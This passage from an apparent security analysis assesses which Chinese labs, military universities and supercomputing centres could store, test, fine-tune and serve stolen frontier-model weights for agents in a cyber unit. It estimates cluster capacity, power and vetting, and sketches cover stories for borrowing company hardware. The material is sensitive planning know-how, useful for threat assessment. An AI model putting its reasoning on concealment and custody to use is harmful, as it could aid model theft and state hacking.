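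The only figure for the lab's staff, more than 1,800 people, is weak because it comes from an undated profile copied on the site village.do and includes part-timers and people with a second employer. That is five times the number of researchers on DeepSeek's main papers, but most of the lab's staff probably don't work on language models. According to Shenzhen Government Online, the lab also works with hundreds of researchers from Chinese and foreign institutions.

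An open laboratory can still do secret work. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets sorts people who handle secrets into three grades by the sensitivity of their posts and requires vetting, limits on foreign travel and a period of restrictions after they leave. The lab could vet twenty people and give them a closed room with a few disconnected racks, which would be enough for a trial. A service for a thousand agents would use much of Cloud Brain II and involve many more of the people who maintain it.

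### Zhejiang Lab, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI

The Zhejiang provincial government founded Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou in September 2017 with Zhejiang University and Alibaba. Alibaba has its own cloud and models, so it could probably lend the lab machines if the lab lacked them. It would also be the company most likely to learn what the lab was doing with them.

The lab's best-known computing project is the Three-Body Computing Constellation, which it is building with the Chinese company ADA Space. The first twelve satellites went into orbit in May 2025. They carry a model with 8 billion parameters, exchange data by laser, and can together do about 5 quadrillion operations a second. An H100 does about 2 quadrillion at 8 bits, so the twelve satellites have as much computing power as two or three H100s, and the full constellation of 2,800 would have as much as about 500.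 The satellites are useful for sorting images before sending them to the ground, but they have no bearing on whether the lab could run a frontier model.

The lab has adapted open models from Meta and Alibaba with about 70 billion parameters into GeoGPT, an assistant for geologists and other earth scientists. These models are five times the size of the one behind the military assistant ChatBIT, but less than a tenth the size of Large 4. The lab's researchers were also on the team that won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum circuit on a new Sunway supercomputer. The Jiangnan Institute, which belongs to the Cyberspace Force, helped to develop the Sunway line, so some of the lab's staff have worked on a descendant of military machines. The lab doesn't publish how many accelerators it owns. It could probably run a trial, but it has no publicly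 known model close to the frontier.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city launched in 2020, has a much stronger record. In February 2026 it published Intern-S1-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model for scientific work with about a trillion parameters, 22 billion of them active. It also develops LMDeploy, an open-source serving engine similar to vLLM. Few state bodies have engineers who both train models of this size and write the software that serves them. If stolen weights came without the code, this laboratory would probably be the state body best able to work out the model's design.

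The Shanghai AI Laboratory's computing power is harder to judge. NDTV's *Explained* (2025), a copy of a Reuters review, mentions a paper in which the laboratory's researchers and three universities used four H200s to train a detector of AI-generated images. That small project is almost no evidence of what the whole laboratory has, since it must have had access to thousands of accelerators to train Intern-S1-Pro. Secrecy would be a bigger problem, because the laboratory publishes its models and code, and its researchers work closely with several universities.

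The Beijing Academy of AI, a non-profit that the science ministry and Beijing's city government backed in 2018, has lost much of its lead. In June 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.75 trillion parameters, then one of the largest in the world. Tang Jie, who led the project, is a founder of Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, founded Moonshot. An agency that wanted the skills behind Wu Dao would now find more of them at those two companies. The United States put the academy on the Entity List in March 2025, so it would lose little more if Washington accused it of holding stolen weights.

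### The 474-node cluster in Changsha

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is part of China's armed forces, so it can vet, post and discipline its staff in ways that a civilian laboratory can't. Its engineers built Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, each of which was once the world's fastest supercomputer. When the United States blocked sales of Intel chips for Tianhe-2 in 2015, the university designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, to replace them. So it has already had to write fast software for an unfamiliar chip without an American supplier's help.

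The largest contract in WireScreen's records is NUDT's 395.99 million yuan ($55 million) award to Digital China, a listed distributor, for a 474-node cluster. WireScreen's announcement does not specify what the nodes contain, but the price comes to about 835,000 yuan per node, including each node's share of the network, storage and installation. An ordinary two-processor server usually costs a fraction of that, so at least some of the nodes probably have accelerators.

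Reuters' records show that Wuhan University of Technology recently paid 86,000 yuan per A100, Beihang University 122,000 per A800, and Northwestern Polytechnical University 437,000 per H200. The table below uses those prices to estimate what 835,000 yuan could have bought, leaving some money for the rest of the node. It converts the chips to H200 equivalents by memory bandwidth and assumes 1.4 agents per H200, as in the test by Artificial Analysis.

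| Contents of each node | Accelerators in total | Total memory | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight A100s with 80 GB each | 3,792 | 303 TB | About 2,200 |
| Four A800s with 80 GB each | 1,896 | 152 TB | About 1,100 |
| One H200 | 474 | 67 TB | About 660 |
| Ordinary processors only | None | Unknown | A few |

The agent counts are upper estimates, since older chips usually perform worse than their bandwidth suggests. The university may also have bought the cluster in an earlier year at different prices, or mixed several kinds of node. A100s seem the most likely choice. Most of the patents in the Reuters review that mention the A100 came from NUDT and other schools that do military research, and one of them was filed as late as June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's autonomous military combat drone powered by DeepSeek highlights Nvidia reliance*.

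With any of the three accelerators, the cluster could hold many copies of a frontier model and serve a unit of several hundred agents or more. With only ordinary processors, it could still run a trial. A modern two-processor server reads about half a terabyte a second from memory, so the 49 GB of active weights in an 8-bit copy of Large 4 would limit each server to about ten tokens a second. In every case, NUDT would have to divert the machines from the work it bought them for.

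Further training would be slower on this cluster than on Mistral's. If it holds 3,792 A100s, their peak 16-bit performance is about 1.2 exaflops, an eighth that of Mistral's 3,800 Blackwell chips. A run that takes ten days on Mistral's cluster would take almost three months, and by then a stolen model would have lost most or all of its lead.

Some of the university's computing is on a smaller scale. In a March 2026 notice on its website, it asked for designs to turn the fourth and sixth floors of part of a campus building into a data centre, one floor at a time. The building dates from 1981 and was originally a library, according to a notice of 6 May 2026 from the university's College of Electronic Science. The two floors held the book stacks. They have ceilings 2.2 metres high and can bear 250 to 300 kilograms per square metre. Designers of new data centres usually allow for about three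 times that weight. The university therefore asked the designers to check the weight of the racks and of the frames that will spread their load.

The site has a 1,250-kilovolt-ampere substation. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, and cooling adds perhaps a third more, so the substation could power about 80 such servers if nothing else used it, close to the 90 that a thousand agents need. The notices don't connect the site to the 474-node cluster or to language models, but they do show how a military university gets new computing space when it has no suitable building, and that the university was still looking for a designer in May.

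### Skills at NUDT and the Academy of Military Sciences

NUDT's researchers also know how to split a language model across many chips. In 2022 they published Merak, a system that automatically divides training work among accelerators. In tests on 64 GPUs with models of up to 20 billion parameters, it was up to 1.6 times as fast as existing systems. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, but the method addresses the problem a thief faces with a model too big for one server.

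But NUDT is large, and the department that bought a language-model tool from the contractor TRS may have had no access to the people who worked on Merak. An agency that gave the weights to NUDT would need the university's leaders to bring the right people together.

The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's main research institute and, like NUDT, reports directly to the Central Military Commission. Two of its bodies, the Military Science Information Research Center and the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology, worked on ChatBIT. The academy would be well suited to deciding what a stolen model could be used for, because it studies how the PLA should fight and what weapons it should develop. It is less suited to running one, since its published language-model work uses small models and there is no public record of a large computer there. It could easily install a few nodes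 for a trial, and its officers would be well placed to write the test questions.

### What defence-linked universities buy

The Seven Sons of National Defense are seven civilian universities with long ties to the arms industry, including Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University. Five of the seven are among the buyers in The Wire China's review of Nvidia's partners. The table lists purchases and rentals with known chip counts by three of the seven and by one PLA university. It draws on Reuters, NDTV and two Tom's Hardware articles, *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* and *Despite sanctions, Chinese military, universities, and government bodies procure Nvidia GPUs*.

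| University | Date | Chips | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbin Institute of Technology | May 2023 | 6 A100s | Training a language model |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | July 2025 | 8 A100s | Unknown |
| PLA Air Force Medical University | August 2025, tender only | 8 H200s | Language models for medicine and biosurveillance |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | January 2026 | Two rentals of servers with 8 H200s | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
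| Beihang University | March 2026 | 4 A100s | Machine learning |
| Beihang University | April 2026 | 4 A800s | Unknown |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, another institute | April 2026 | Rental of at least 24 A100s | Simulations of structures and fluids |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, management school | October 2026 | 2 H200s | Unknown |

Only one of these orders is for more than eight chips in one server, and it is a rental for engineering simulations. Other reviews found the same pattern. Thubron reports that Bloomberg found at least seven universities with military ties that had sought H200s and more than 25 universities and laboratories using or seeking older Nvidia chips. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS counted between July 2025 and mid-January 2026 would fill only seven servers, and their buyers were in at least six cities. Some purchases, such as a Shanghai Maritime University tender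 for chips to control a container terminal remotely, had little to do with language models.

These counts are too low, as C4ADS (2026) acknowledges, because they include only chips that the documents name and cover about six months. The purchases are better documented than most military ones. Reuters notes that Chinese law requires public buyers to check, before signing, that a supplier can deliver. An earlier Reuters review found that most tenders made payment conditional on delivery and installation, so most of the chips probably arrived, though the records don't prove it.

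The totals are small even compared with one local government's request. NDTV reports that in July 2025 a firm owned by Binhai county in Jiangsu province asked for 48 servers with 384 H200s, almost seven times as many chips as C4ADS counted at all the universities and institutes together. Tsinghua University, which is not one of the seven, bought about 80 A100s between the 2022 ban and the end of 2023.

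The rentals by Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school are the most relevant to stolen weights. The two contracts cost 441,700 and 441,000 yuan for seven months each, or about 11 yuan ($1.50) per chip-hour if each was for one server. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences had an offer of 10 yuan per chip-hour for H800s. Buying eight H200s at the price the management school paid would have cost about 3.5 million yuan, eight times as much as renting them for seven months.

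Together the two rentals provided about 82,000 chip-hours, more than the 53,000 that Gnani.AI used for its 30-billion-parameter model and enough for at least a hundred of the small reinforcement-learning runs in *Beyond Reward Engineering*. The school didn't disclose which models it trained or why. But it teaches hacking, and it was paying for practice in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the two methods a thief would use to adapt a stolen model to cyber work. Students with those skills may be more useful to a spy service than the school's chips.

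A server with eight H200s can hold a 4-bit copy of Large 4 or DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so any university that owned one could run a trial. The universities couldn't easily combine their servers into one service, because different departments own them or rent them from different companies. Reuters found little information about where the rented servers were.

### Does supercomputing experience carry over?

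NUDT, the Jiangnan Institute and Zhejiang Lab all have more experience with supercomputers than with language models, and several national supercomputing centres could offer staff who know how to run very large machines. Much of this expertise would help in running a frontier model. In a weather or physics simulation, each node computes part of the problem and exchanges results with other nodes many times a second. A mixture-of-experts model spread over many accelerators also needs fast communication, because each accelerator must send its tokens to the chips that hold the right experts. Some simulations use the same all-to-all exchange, and supercomputer engineers have spent decades making it fast.

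They also write kernels for unusual chips. The LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen has 20,480 nodes, each with two Chinese processors and no separate accelerators. Dongarra (2026), a report by the computer scientist Jack Dongarra, puts each processor's speed at 241 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The whole machine therefore reaches almost 10 exaflops, slightly more than the peak of Mistral's training cluster. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer*, keeping its matrix units busy took a lot of joint work on kernels, scheduling and the placement of data in fast and slow memory. Anyone who writes a serving engine for a new chip has to solve the same problems.

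In 2022 a group led from Tsinghua University published BaGuaLu, a system for training very large models, and used it to start training a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters on a new Sunway supercomputer. The model was five times the size of Kimi K3. The run tested speed, and the group didn't train the model long enough to make it useful. But it shows that engineers with supercomputer experience can spread a model over a huge number of processors, which is the hardest part of further training.

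Supercomputer staff have less experience serving models to users. A simulation runs for hours or days and saves its state at intervals, so if a node fails at night, staff can restart the simulation in the morning from the last saved point. A cyber unit's agents need answers within seconds at any hour, so the operator has to add and drop requests continuously, manage thousands of conversation caches and replace a failed node without stopping the rest. Supercomputer staff rarely do this, and they may never have worked with tokenizers or chat formats. They could learn by running open-weight models, probably in weeks or months.

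China's newest large machines are meant for both scientific computing and AI. Global Times' *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (2026) describes the Sugon 8000, which can connect more than 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators and, according to the state broadcaster, runs scientific simulations as well as training and inference for large models. Sugon's ten showcase projects were scientific, such as simulations of stars and materials, so they are little evidence of how well the machine runs a language model. Supercomputing centres already deal with the main engineering difficulties listed by an analyst quoted in the article: fast connections, storage, liquid cooling, scheduling and long-term stability.

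Some supercomputing centres also have Nvidia hardware, so they would not need to port the model to Chinese chips. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports that a national centre in Shandong province still obtains this hardware despite American sanctions.

A supercomputing team would be a good choice for a trial or a training run, but a weaker one for a service that runs all day. NUDT fits the trial and training role better than the Cyberspace Force's hacking units do. The university could keep the weights, test them and train them further, while the units sent requests over a military network. This would move custody away from the hackers but keep the weights inside the armed forces.

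### Borrowing a company's machines

If a laboratory or university lacked accelerators, it could ask a company for some. Research groups in China already run large jobs on Huawei hardware. In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University announced that they had used 1,000 Ascend chips to retrain DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters, to avoid politically sensitive topics. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that a group including Huawei fine-tuned all the weights of the larger V4 Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. That claim comes from Shenzhen's city government, via the South China Morning Post, and the result has not been independently tested.

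The numbers are plausible, since V4 Pro takes 19 TB during training at 12 bytes per weight, and 1,000 of these chips have 128 TB. Peng Cheng Lab's old Cloud Brain II has about as much memory and somewhat more peak arithmetic, so in theory it could do the same work. The lab may lack software for the older chip, and Huawei is the best source of that.

The lab could also use a cluster in its own city, Shenzhen. DIGITIMES describes it as having about 14,000 Ascend 910C chips, which companies, universities and institutes share, with 92 percent of its capacity in use. The idle 8 percent is about 1,100 chips, roughly what a thousand agents would need. Some of that idle capacity is short gaps between jobs, so the city would have to move some users off the cluster. The cluster's software isolates faults and divides the machines among users, but its administrators would still control the servers that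 held the weights.

Zhengzhou has an even larger shared machine. The Henan government's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) reports that Sugon has installed 60,000 accelerators there for scientific AI, connected to the national supercomputing network. The PLA's Information Engineering University, which trains many of China's military hackers, is in the same city, but no public evidence links it to the cluster. Because researchers across the country can access the cluster, it would be a bad place for a state secret unless the operator physically disconnected part of it.

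In such a deal, a laboratory has an advantage over a spy service because it has an ordinary reason to run a large model. It could tell the company's engineers that the model was its own. This would be more believable from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published a trillion-parameter model, than from Zhejiang Lab, which hasn't. But training a model of that size occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks, and Huawei's engineers, who help to maintain Cloud Brain, would know whether Peng Cheng Lab had done it. The lab might instead say that it had taken a published model and trained it further on secret data, as long as the two designs looked similar enough.

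A military university could borrow machines most safely by having the supplier install them on its campus, where only the university's own staff would load the weights. Three of Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 systems would be enough to run a thousand agents. Each draws about 560 kilowatts, so the substation beside the old library in Changsha could power one system and its cooling. NUDT's main computing centre can presumably power several, since Tianhe-class supercomputers draw many megawatts.
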